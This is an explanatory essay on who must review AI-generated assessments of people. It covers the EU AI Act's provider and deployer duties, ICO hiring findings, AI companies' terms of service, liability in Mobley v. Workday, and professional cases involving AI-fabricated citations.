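# Who must review AI-generated assessments before they affect people: human oversight duties, disclaimers and contracts

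## AI-generated assessments and the parties involved

An AI-generated assessment is a score, ranking, recommendation, diagnosis or report that an AI system produces about a person or case. Organisations buy these assessments to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to or which patient a doctor should see first. The seller usually describes them as help for a human decision-maker and leaves the buyer to check them.

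Hiring offers some of the best evidence on how organisations use these tools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. The employers volunteered, so they may well be more careful than most. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, their tools score and rank CVs and written applications, rate candidates on behaviour games or psychometric tests, and score interview transcripts. Some predict a candidate's personality type from the language and tone of their speech on video. Most of this happens before the candidate has dealt with a person.

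Not every automatic filter produces an assessment. Employers also use yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and a "no" ends the application. The ICO does not count that outcome as a decision, because the system applies a static rule and evaluates nothing about the candidate. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes a similar distinction. Under the amended Article 3, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".

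A lender's model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income and repayment history, and the lender approves, refuses or prices the loan accordingly. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists credit scoring, employment decisions and insurance pricing among the purposes that can make a system high-risk, the category with the Act's strictest rules for permitted uses. In medicine, a system might mark a suspected tumour on a scan or rank emergency patients by urgency. A consultant might sign a report, drafted by a language model, on which of a customer's departments are overstaffed. The output is then prose instead of a number, so errors can be hidden in fluent writing, and the report may never name the people who lose their jobs.

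### The hiring example

An employer receives 10,000 applications. It buys a tool that scores the applicants and rejects those below a threshold. In its terms, the supplier calls the scores assistive and makes the employer responsible for human review. One recruiter does this review by opening lists of rejections and confirming them in batches.

The ICO describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If 9,000 applicants fell below the threshold, the recruiter would need 75 hours to look at them all for 30 seconds each. Saving that time is a large part of why employers buy these tools.

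Something close to batch confirmation also happens in practice. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Most employers who spoke to the ICO thought they were using their tools to support decisions, but the ICO's evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice.

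### The chain of parties

Five parties are involved when an AI-generated assessment leads an employer to reject a job applicant. The model developer trains a general-purpose model, such as a language model that can read an applicant's written answers. The supplier builds a hiring tool on that model and sells it. The client, here the employer, buys the tool and acts on its output. The reviewer, here the recruiter, is the person who checks the output. The assessed person is the applicant, who has signed no contract with the supplier and often knows little about the tool. The ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about the tool or only referred them to a third party's privacy policy.

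In practice, several parties can shape one assessment. Workday, a US company that sells personnel software, is the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California over its applicant-screening features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on the court filings, Workday told the court that two different companies had built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer switches the features on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. A client's settings can matter a good deal. In the tools the ICO saw, recruiters set how much weight a score gives to traits such as adaptability. A low score may therefore come from the underlying model, the supplier's design, the employer's weights or a badly scanned CV.

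Knowledge is also spread along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that users understand best how they will use a system and how a failure would affect them, but they may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the chain has already found. In the hiring example, the employer cannot see why the model gave one applicant 41 points and another 62, and the supplier may not know that a single recruiter is confirming hundreds of rejections. No party controls the whole chain, and the paper concludes that a law that places every obligation on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

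*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, which can make it less effective when those users lack practical control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ownership, arguing that recording a downstream company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. These arguments concern where responsibility ought to lie, but a statute or contract can still put it elsewhere, and much of the dispute is about how far each should do so.

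### Provider and deployer

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the Act's two main roles, the provider and the deployer. The Act does not divide the chain into suppliers and clients.

A provider is any person or organisation, public or private, that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

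In the hiring example, the supplier is the provider of the tool and the employer is its deployer. The recruiter is neither, because they use the tool under the employer's authority. The model developer is the provider of the model, but not of the hiring tool. Article 2 extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union when their system's output is used in the Union. Some writers use "deployer" more loosely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* uses it for the company that adapts a trained model for a specific use, which under the Act would often be the provider of the resulting system.

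One company can be both provider and deployer. The Act's phrase "putting into service" covers supplying a system either to a deployer for first use or for one's own use. Suppose the employer has its own engineers build a scoring system and runs it under its own name on its own applicants. It is a provider because it developed the system and put it into service, and a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 83*, part of the Act's preamble, a company that acts in more than one role at once should meet the obligations of all of them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood stresses that the classification always depends on the facts and that a contract alone cannot assign it. The firm expects the roles to become harder to distinguish as more businesses ask for tools trained on their own data.

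A client can also become a provider without building anything. Article 25 names three ways in which this happens:

- The client puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* gives the example of a "white label" product, which one company develops for others to sell or use under their own brand. Here the Act leaves room for a contract to allocate the obligations differently.
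- The client makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- The client changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that takes a general chatbot, sold for drafting emails, and sets it to rank job applicants would be a likely case.

The original provider is then no longer considered the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause in a supplier's documents can therefore leave an employer with a provider's duties but very little of the information needed to carry them out.

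Some companies are hard to classify as providers or deployers. As a rule of thumb, *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) classes a company as a provider if it wraps existing AI software in its own product and offers it to others, and as a deployer if it buys or licenses the software. The guide also generally treats a company that runs a language model on its own servers for its own staff as a provider, even if the company makes no substantial changes. That reading is open to doubt, because under Article 3 a provider must have developed the system or had it developed, and installing someone else's model is not obviously either. Guidelines from the European Commission's AI Office on responsibilities along the chain may settle the point. The office was still drafting them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

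The roles already exist in law, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. EU legislators postponed them to late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) likewise reports that the Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

### Three questions about responsibility

"Who is responsible for the check?" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI-generated assessments often slide from one to another.

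The duty to review an AI-generated assessment applies before anyone has suffered harm. The EU AI Act places it on the deployer of a high-risk system, which under the European Commission's *Article 26* page must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In recruitment, the organisation owes this duty even though a recruiter does the reviewing. UK data protection law is looser. According to the ICO, an employer may either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or let the system decide alone and apply a set of legal safeguards. So in the UK, it is possible that nobody has to review a given rejection before it goes out.

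If nobody reviews an assessment, whom a regulator can punish depends on who owed the duty and on the regulator's powers. The regulator does not need to find an applicant who lost a job. The ICO has committed to holding employers to account if they fail to respect people's information rights. It asks less of the companies that develop the tools, expecting them to look again at how they design and market their products with human involvement in mind. It had noted earlier that many of these companies did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but that employers could still use the scores to make them. The employers in *Recruitment rewired* have not yet faced any consequences, since the findings came from voluntary conversations and not from an investigation.

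Finally, it can mean who must compensate the person harmed. The assessed person has to show a legal wrong, a loss, and a link between the loss and the party being sued. This is the central issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that the plaintiff alleges the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could count as an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The ruling let the claims go forward but did not decide who was at fault.

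In filings of 10 November 2026, Workday responded by using a supplier's disclaimer as its legal defence. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and argued that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Bot Mutiny reports that, on this argument, the court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers another way to hold suppliers liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the directive extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, to the makers of defective software.

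The three answers can be different parties in the same case. If the employer in the hiring example were in the EU and the high-risk duties were in force, the employer would have to organise the review, and a regulator that objected to the batch confirmations would start with the employer. A rejected applicant who suspected that the scores penalised older people might still want to sue the supplier, whose terms the applicant never agreed to. Even if the recruiter read all 10,000 applications carefully and satisfied any regulator that asked about review, the employer could still owe compensation for a discriminatory rejection.

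Writers, regulators and litigants give four main answers to the question of who should be responsible for checking AI-generated assessments. Some say the client must review them, because the client chose the tool and decides what to do with its output. Others say the law should divide the duty, so that the provider and the deployer are each responsible for what they can control. A third group would hold the maker of an assessment responsible for it, regardless of the terms of sale. Finally, some critics reject the idea, which the other three views share to some degree, that responsibility should rest on a human reviewer. They argue that a recruiter who has to confirm thousands of rejections is unlikely to catch the errors that matter.

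## The case that whoever uses the output must review it

Some argue that the client should review an AI-generated assessment because the client turns it into a rejection, a refused loan or a course of treatment. They say an error does no harm before that step, and the client is best placed to catch it then. Suppliers write this view into their contracts. Lawyers, doctors and accountants worked under a version of this rule long before AI, because professionals are responsible for work they adopt from others.

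### Context and control

In the hiring example, the employer knows things the supplier does not. It may know that the job involves night shifts, that some of last year's best apprentices had poor grades, and that its scanner sometimes cuts off the second page of a CV. It also made the most important choices, which were to buy the tool, set the threshold, and reject people on their scores instead of using them only to decide which applications to read first. The recruiter works for the employer, so only the employer can give them more time or better training.

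Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, gave this kind of argument its standard form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Here, that party seems to be the employer. If a reviewer's time costs £20 an hour, spending 30 seconds on each rejected application would take 75 hours and cost £1,500. Spending five minutes on each would take 750 hours and cost £15,000, or £150 for each of 100 people hired. The supplier could employ its own reviewers, but they would take just as long and know less about the job.

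The employer also has a financial incentive to review less, because it keeps the money it saves by reading fewer applications. If the supplier had to pay for every wrongful rejection, the employer could cut its review further at the supplier's expense.

The case is strongest for general-purpose models. The same language model may draft a wedding speech and rank forty job applicants, and its developer usually cannot tell whether the ranking is a classroom exercise or part of a real hiring decision. In the introduction to its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promises users as much control as possible over its tools and warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". A developer that had to guarantee every output for every use would probably forbid many useful applications, or charge all its customers for risks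 that a few of them create.

The maker of a hiring tool has a weaker case, because it knows that employers will use its scores to reject people. It can argue only that the employer controls the decision, and Workday made this kind of argument in its defence in *Mobley v. Workday*. But the employer's control is incomplete, since the supplier decides what the recruiter sees next to each score and whether one click can confirm five hundred rejections.

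### Four kinds of clause

A supplier's small print, often all called "the disclaimer", usually combines descriptions of the output, duties to review it, bans on certain uses and limits on liability. These clauses have quite different effects.

A description mostly states what the output is not. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, users agree not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, describe the output of ChatGPT for Financial Services as "for informational purposes only". Such a clause doesn't require anyone to do anything. It mainly affects what a disappointed user can claim the supplier promised. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out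 Legal Advice* (2025), points out that a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract to give legal advice, so the claim is harder to make when the terms state that the product gives no such advice. A description can also affect whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the classification takes into account the purpose that the provider specifies.

AI companies' terms do require customers to review output, though often loosely. OpenAI requires individuals to evaluate output before they use or share it, "including using human review as appropriate". Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses that use its Claude models must determine where human review is appropriate. They must also warn their own users to check factual statements independently, so a supplier that builds a hiring tool on Claude has to pass the warning on to the employer. According to the journalist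 David Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use output from its Copilot assistant and does not guarantee that the output is suitable for decision-making.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forms part of its business terms, has recently become much more specific about human review. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations before anyone uses them to implement a decision. These include recommendations on "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", credit decisions, insurance pricing and medical triage. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and any licence the law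 requires for that activity. The reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what they decide. The user of the model must also tell the assessed person that AI produced the recommendation.

The recruiter who confirms rejections in batches would almost certainly fail this test, however experienced, because they do not evaluate anything. Before the change, their employer might have argued that the rule did not cover it, because Anthropic said in August 2025 that its requirements for high-risk uses applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. These requirements now apply to anyone who uses its products to make such a recommendation.

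Anthropic does not require review of internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation. A recruiter who asks Claude to rank 200 CVs must review the ranking, but one who asks for a three-line summary of each CV and rejects people after reading only the summaries seems to fall outside the rule. A person still makes that decision, but an applicant can lose the job because of an omission from a summary, just as they can because of a low score. Anthropic also waives the review for a few decisions that are wholly in someone's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for moving a job applicant to the interview stage.

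Some uses are banned no matter how carefully anyone reviews the output. OpenAI forbids customers to evaluate or classify people by "their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Read literally, this would rule out using an OpenAI model to rate applicants for adaptability or predict their personality type, both of which the ICO saw hiring tools do. OpenAI may mean something narrower, since it gives social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes as examples. A supplier building such a tool would be wise to ask OpenAI whether the ban covers it.

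If something goes wrong, OpenAI's terms for individuals cap what it owes at $100 or the last 12 months' payments for the service, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, that is $240. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the period is six months, so someone paying the same amount could recover at most $120. For businesses, Anthropic generally limits each side's liability to 12 months' fees, which Barry reports is typical of the large suppliers.

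The indemnities may matter more than the caps. Anthropic promises to defend its business customers against claims that output infringes intellectual property rights, but not against claims that a score was discriminatory. In return, the customer must defend Anthropic against claims that arise when the customer or its users break the Usage Policy, and the liability cap does not apply to that promise. If a supplier builds its hiring tool on Claude, the employer skips the review, and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic, the supplier could have to run the defence and pay any damages, unless Anthropic was at fault in a way the contract lists. That depends on how far a court would enforce the clause, and the applicant has not agreed to any of these terms.

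### OpenAI's two rules on decisions about people

OpenAI has two rules on decisions about people that look inconsistent at first. In its terms for individuals, it forbids any use of output about someone that could affect them legally or materially, such as in decisions about credit, employment, housing or medical care. In its usage policies, it forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in much the same areas "without human review", so it appears to allow these decisions if someone reviews the output.

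The two rules are compatible because they cover different services. The usage policies apply to everyone, including companies with enterprise accounts, as the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* stresses about the October 2025 version. The terms for individuals add a stricter rule for those users. The usage policies contain only prohibitions, so a decision they do not forbid can still breach the terms for individuals. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and rejects people based on the answers is breaking those terms, even if they read every CV. A landlord who asks ChatGPT which of two applicants would make the better tenant is breaking them too, and probably does not know the rule exists. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

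An employer with a business account signs a different contract, the Services Agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate. Its restrictions include no general ban on decisions about people. A version dated 1 January 2026 has since replaced it, and ConductAtlas found the new version still posted in October. Unless OpenAI added a ban in that version, the employer may use the output to reject applicants as long as a person reviews it. OpenAI does not explain why it treats businesses and individuals differently. Perhaps it expects only businesses to be able to organise a review.

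OpenAI's usage policies became broader on 20 November 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI had forbidden automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The rule now also covers "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to essential services. The change makes it harder to argue that an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) only sent a rejection email and made no decision. OpenAI also requires users of Dots, its personal agents, to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

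However, OpenAI's usage policies do not define human review. An employer could claim that batch confirmation is enough, and OpenAI would have to argue about what the term means. Anthropic's wording makes that claim much harder to make.

### Selling what the terms disclaim

Critics object that suppliers market their tools for uses that their terms disclaim. In October 2025 OpenAI restated its rule against tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, replied that the company wanted to "have it both ways" by avoiding liability for bad advice while still earning money from people who wanted advice. In their view the companies should be accountable because they design chatbots to imitate the language of doctors and lawyers, and the imitation is convincing.

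OpenAI's answer came from Karan Singhal, the head of its health AI team, who wrote, according to Bloomberg Government, that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would remain a great resource for understanding legal and health information. This is a fair reply when a patient asks what a blood test measures, but it is less convincing for some of the products that OpenAI sells to professionals. The header of the current Services Agreement, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, lists one called ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI tells users of another, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to verify the information and to exercise "independent professional judgment in decision-making about a patient". In the same agreement, OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

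The first statement closely follows the wording of US rules that exempt some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. A hospital can reconcile it with the second by treating the tool as a reference work that a doctor consults. Still, most decisions about a patient relate to diagnosis or treatment.

Suppliers argue that they cannot guarantee probabilistic outputs. Barry accepts that this has some force for a consumer chatbot, but much less when a supplier sells nearly the same model at a premium as infrastructure for consequential decisions. Jason Barnwell, the chief legal officer of the software company Agiloft, told him that the terms have the same basic structure that businesses have accepted from software vendors for decades. That is a reasonable defence if buyers know what they are accepting, and many may not. Kevin Williams, an AI consultant, said he sees companies give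 ChatGPT or Copilot to hundreds of employees with about as much scrutiny as a newsletter subscription. According to Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, large banks could demand disclosure of known problems and an accuracy warranty for a specific use, but Barry writes that most are not using that bargaining power.

OpenAI has since changed the rule that started the argument. The 2025 wording forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thought OpenAI might even countersue a user for breaking its terms if the user accused it of malpractice. He expected the policy to hurt people who represent themselves in court, since they would keep using ChatGPT. The November 2026 wording forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others without a professional's involvement.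 Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease no longer seems to be breaking this rule. The duty to involve a lawyer now falls on the business that offers a tool to the public, which is a better arrangement, although OpenAI still takes on none of the duty itself.

### Professionals who adopt the work

The better argument for the client's responsibility comes from the professions. Under ISA 620, the international auditing standard on the use of experts, an auditor keeps sole responsibility for the audit opinion even if an outside specialist valued half the company's assets. Some legislators have extended this idea to AI. A California law in force since January 2025, summarised by Baker Donelson, requires health providers to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages that give patients clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read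 and approved are exempt.

The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, applied the idea to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which interprets its model rules of professional conduct. Under the opinion, a lawyer may use generative AI but must independently verify its output before relying on it, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Responsibility also extends beyond the person using the tool to managing lawyers, who must set clear policies and train their staff.

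In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England heard together two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. A barrister had cited five in one case, and a solicitor had cited 18 in the other, taken from his own client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, and that the same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The barrister denied using AI, but that could not have excused her, because a lawyer who cites a case to a court must know that it exists, wherever the citation came from. The court chose not to start contempt proceedings but referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures.

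Courts continue to punish lawyers for errors in filings drafted with AI. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief that was drafted with AI and contained fabricated quotations.

Consultants have no comparable licence to lose, but their clients can ask for a refund. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said that the recommendations had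 not changed. Although a model may well have produced the errors, the department sought the refund from Deloitte because Deloitte had put its name to the report.

### Checking a citation and checking a score

A lawyer who signs a brief can look up a citation in a few minutes and see whether the case exists, but the recruiter has no database that shows whether an applicant deserved 41 points. The recruiter can read the application and form their own opinion, but that means doing the assessment again. If they would have given 60 points, the difference does not show which score is right. The employer does not find out later either, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

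Other scores raise the same problem. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant's income is correct, but not whether the chance of default is 8% or 14%. Even if the borrower later defaults, either figure could have been right.

A reviewer can still notice that half the CV is missing, that the system has treated a career break as a dismissal, or that the file belongs to someone else with the same name. These are errors in what went into the score, and the employer is usually better placed than the supplier to spot them. The reviewer is much less likely to see that the model gives too little weight to foreign qualifications, because each affected application looks like an ordinary weak one.

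The professional model also depends on outsiders who can inspect the work. In *Ayinde*, the council's lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them. Rudge could check Deloitte's references because the government had published the report. But a rejected applicant usually doesn't see the score and has no access to the other applications for comparison. Lawyers and consultants also owe duties to the client who hired them, who can complain or refuse to pay. The applicant did not hire the recruiter, and no professional regulator can normally stop a careless recruiter from working.

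Those who hold the client responsible have a good answer to part of this: nobody should adopt work they cannot check. A lawyer who cannot find a case leaves it out of the brief, and by the same standard an employer that cannot justify a rejection should not send it. But meeting that standard would mean reading all 9,000 applications properly, which would use up most of the time the tool was meant to save.

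Formal Opinion 512 suggests a faster way to meet the duty. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large number of contracts does not need to read every contract if they have first tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the documents. An employer could similarly have its recruiters assess 500 of the 10,000 applications without seeing the tool's scores, then compare their ratings with those scores. The recruiters' assessments would take about 42 hours at five minutes each.

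Such a test would show whether the tool's scores broadly match the recruiters' judgments, though the recruiters may have biases of their own. It would not help an applicant whom the tool scored wrongly among the other 9,500. The sample would also be too small to settle some of the most important questions. If one applicant in 25 had a foreign degree, it would include about 20 of them, too few to tell a moderate bias from chance. A supplier with hundreds of customers could test the same question on many thousands of applications, if those customers let it use the data. An employer therefore needs the supplier's results to know whether it can rely on the scores, but the clauses that make the employer responsible for the review do not oblige the supplier to provide them.

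## The case for dividing the duty by law, and which assessments the EU AI Act covers

An employer that must review its AI tool's scores depends on the supplier for test results, explanations and a usable screen, but the contract may not require the supplier to provide any of them. Supporters of dividing the duty by law argue that each company should have to do the part that only it can do. Because the supplier designs the tool, only it can show why an applicant scored 41, display the CV next to the score, or add a button that halts a batch of rejections. The recruiter also needs the hours, training and authority to use these features, which only the employer can give.

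Neither part achieves much without the other. Suppose the screen shows enough for a recruiter to recognise half of wrongful rejections, and the recruiter has time to open one file in ten. If the errors are spread evenly, the recruiter will catch about 5% of them. A perfect screen would raise that only to 10%, and opening every file on the existing screen would raise it to 50%. Calabresi's test identifies one party as the cheapest cost avoider, so it is less useful when two parties have to act. A contract could divide the work between them, but a supplier with more bargaining power can leave nearly all of it to the client.

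The EU AI Act divides the duty roughly between a system's provider and its deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider builds the means of oversight into the system where technically feasible, and can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A provider that merely told employers to review every score would not meet its duty. Under Article 26, the deployer must find and support the people who oversee the system.

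One drawback is that if the recruiter misses an error, the supplier can blame the recruiter's haste and the employer can blame the screen. A regulator would have to work out which company failed, though it could at least pursue either.

The Act applies this division only to high-risk systems. It does not require either company to organise human oversight of other systems.

### How a tool becomes high-risk

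There are two routes into the category. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that marks suspected tumours on scans will usually be high-risk for this reason, as a medical device. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. Many of these involve assessing people:

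- Work: recruiting and selecting people, deciding on their conditions, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, and monitoring performance.
- Education: admitting students, marking their work, deciding which level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests.
- Essential services: deciding who gets public benefits, judging creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls or emergency patients.
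- Public authority: assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, examining asylum and visa applications, and assisting judges.

The provider has to classify the tool before selling it, based on the purpose it specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The classification therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the tool that way yet.

Much of the detail on how to read the list comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

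The European Commission interprets the entry on recruitment broadly, to cover a tool that "appreciably influences the decision-making process" even if it does not determine who gets the job. One example in the draft is a tool that ranks candidates or labels them a high or low fit. Recruiters can overrule it, but it is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Another example is a firm that uses AI to screen CVs for apprenticeships. The tool in the hiring example is therefore clearly high-risk. Even a system that targets job advertisements at particular people can be high-risk, since someone who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it.

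The entry on credit has more gaps. It covers systems that assess people for ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits, but the European Commission would leave out premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel. A lender could therefore have duties under the Act when it scores someone for a mortgage, but none when it uses a separate system to score the same person for a holiday loan. A system that sets interest rates is covered only if it also judges creditworthiness. Systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud are exempt. The list covers life and health insurance but not car or home insurance.

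An example in the same draft shows how dividing the duty between two roles can miss the party that makes the decision. A credit agency runs a scoring system and shares the scores with others, who use them to decide on loans or housing. The Commission calls the agency the deployer and the recipient of the score a third party. On that reading, the agency has to arrange human oversight of the scoring, but the lender or landlord that turns someone down has no such duty under the Act.

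The consultant's report on overstaffed departments is harder to classify. The European Commission counts redundancy as a form of dismissal, and includes decisions that a manager formally makes while relying significantly on a system's output. A tool sold to help choose whom to make redundant would therefore be high-risk. A general language model that drafts a report on departments, without assessing any individual, may well not be high-risk, even if people lose their jobs because of the report.

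### Exceptions and profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed purpose, if the system is meant for at least one of four kinds of task. The draft has examples of each:

- A narrow procedural task, such as confirming with the official register that an applicant is a member of the bar.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished document.
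- Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as auditing anonymised hiring records for bias.
- A preparatory task, such as organising the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it.

The European Commission argues for reading these exceptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Scoring or ranking applications is more than a narrow procedural task, and recommending what to do in a particular case is more than a preparatory one. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into a CV reader, a matching module and a ranking module, because the Commission treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

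The four exceptions hardly matter for most AI-generated assessments, because Article 6(3) also makes a system with a listed purpose high-risk whenever it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. Predicting how well an applicant would do a job is profiling, and so is scoring a person's credit. The exceptions mainly apply to software used alongside an assessment, such as interview schedulers.

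The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The same reasoning might exempt a system that neutrally summarises CVs. But the provider classifies the system before sale, assuming that someone will consult the originals. If a recruiter reads only the summaries, an applicant can miss out on the job because of an omission, as can also happen under Anthropic's rule on human review.

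The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages clients to consult before they buy. An authority can overrule the decision and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. As long as the exception stands, the high-risk duties apply to neither the provider nor the deployer, so a provider's judgment about its own product can relieve an employer of its duty to arrange oversight.

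### Human review and terms of service

Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk tool remains high-risk even if it is called assistive or a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. A tool that ranks applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter confirms the rankings. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could escape that category by promising oversight. Human involvement can help a provider only as evidence that the system performs one of the limited tasks in Article 6(3).

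One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the recruiter who confirms rejections in batches. A system checks applicants' employment history, finances and online activity, and labels each applicant low, medium or high risk. The process formally includes human review, but an employer may exclude the "high risk" applicants before a caseworker opens their files. The Commission classes the system as high-risk under the Act.

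The European Commission considers a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. Any limit has to be clear and consistent across the instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. If the provider presents a system in these materials as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing, and may not be able to avoid the high-risk category by adding an exception to their terms.

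Some suppliers' terms would hardly count as exclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic require businesses to review AI-assisted hiring decisions but don't forbid them, so both seem to accept hiring as a possible use of their models. Under the draft guidelines, that could count against them.

Providers could reasonably object that the European Commission turns foreseeable misuse into intended use. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, and the Commission accepts that such misuse is outside a system's intended purpose. Yet the Commission also says that a broadly marketed system is especially likely to be high-risk where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Its position is stronger when the advertising mentions recruitment than when the provider has only failed to rule it out.

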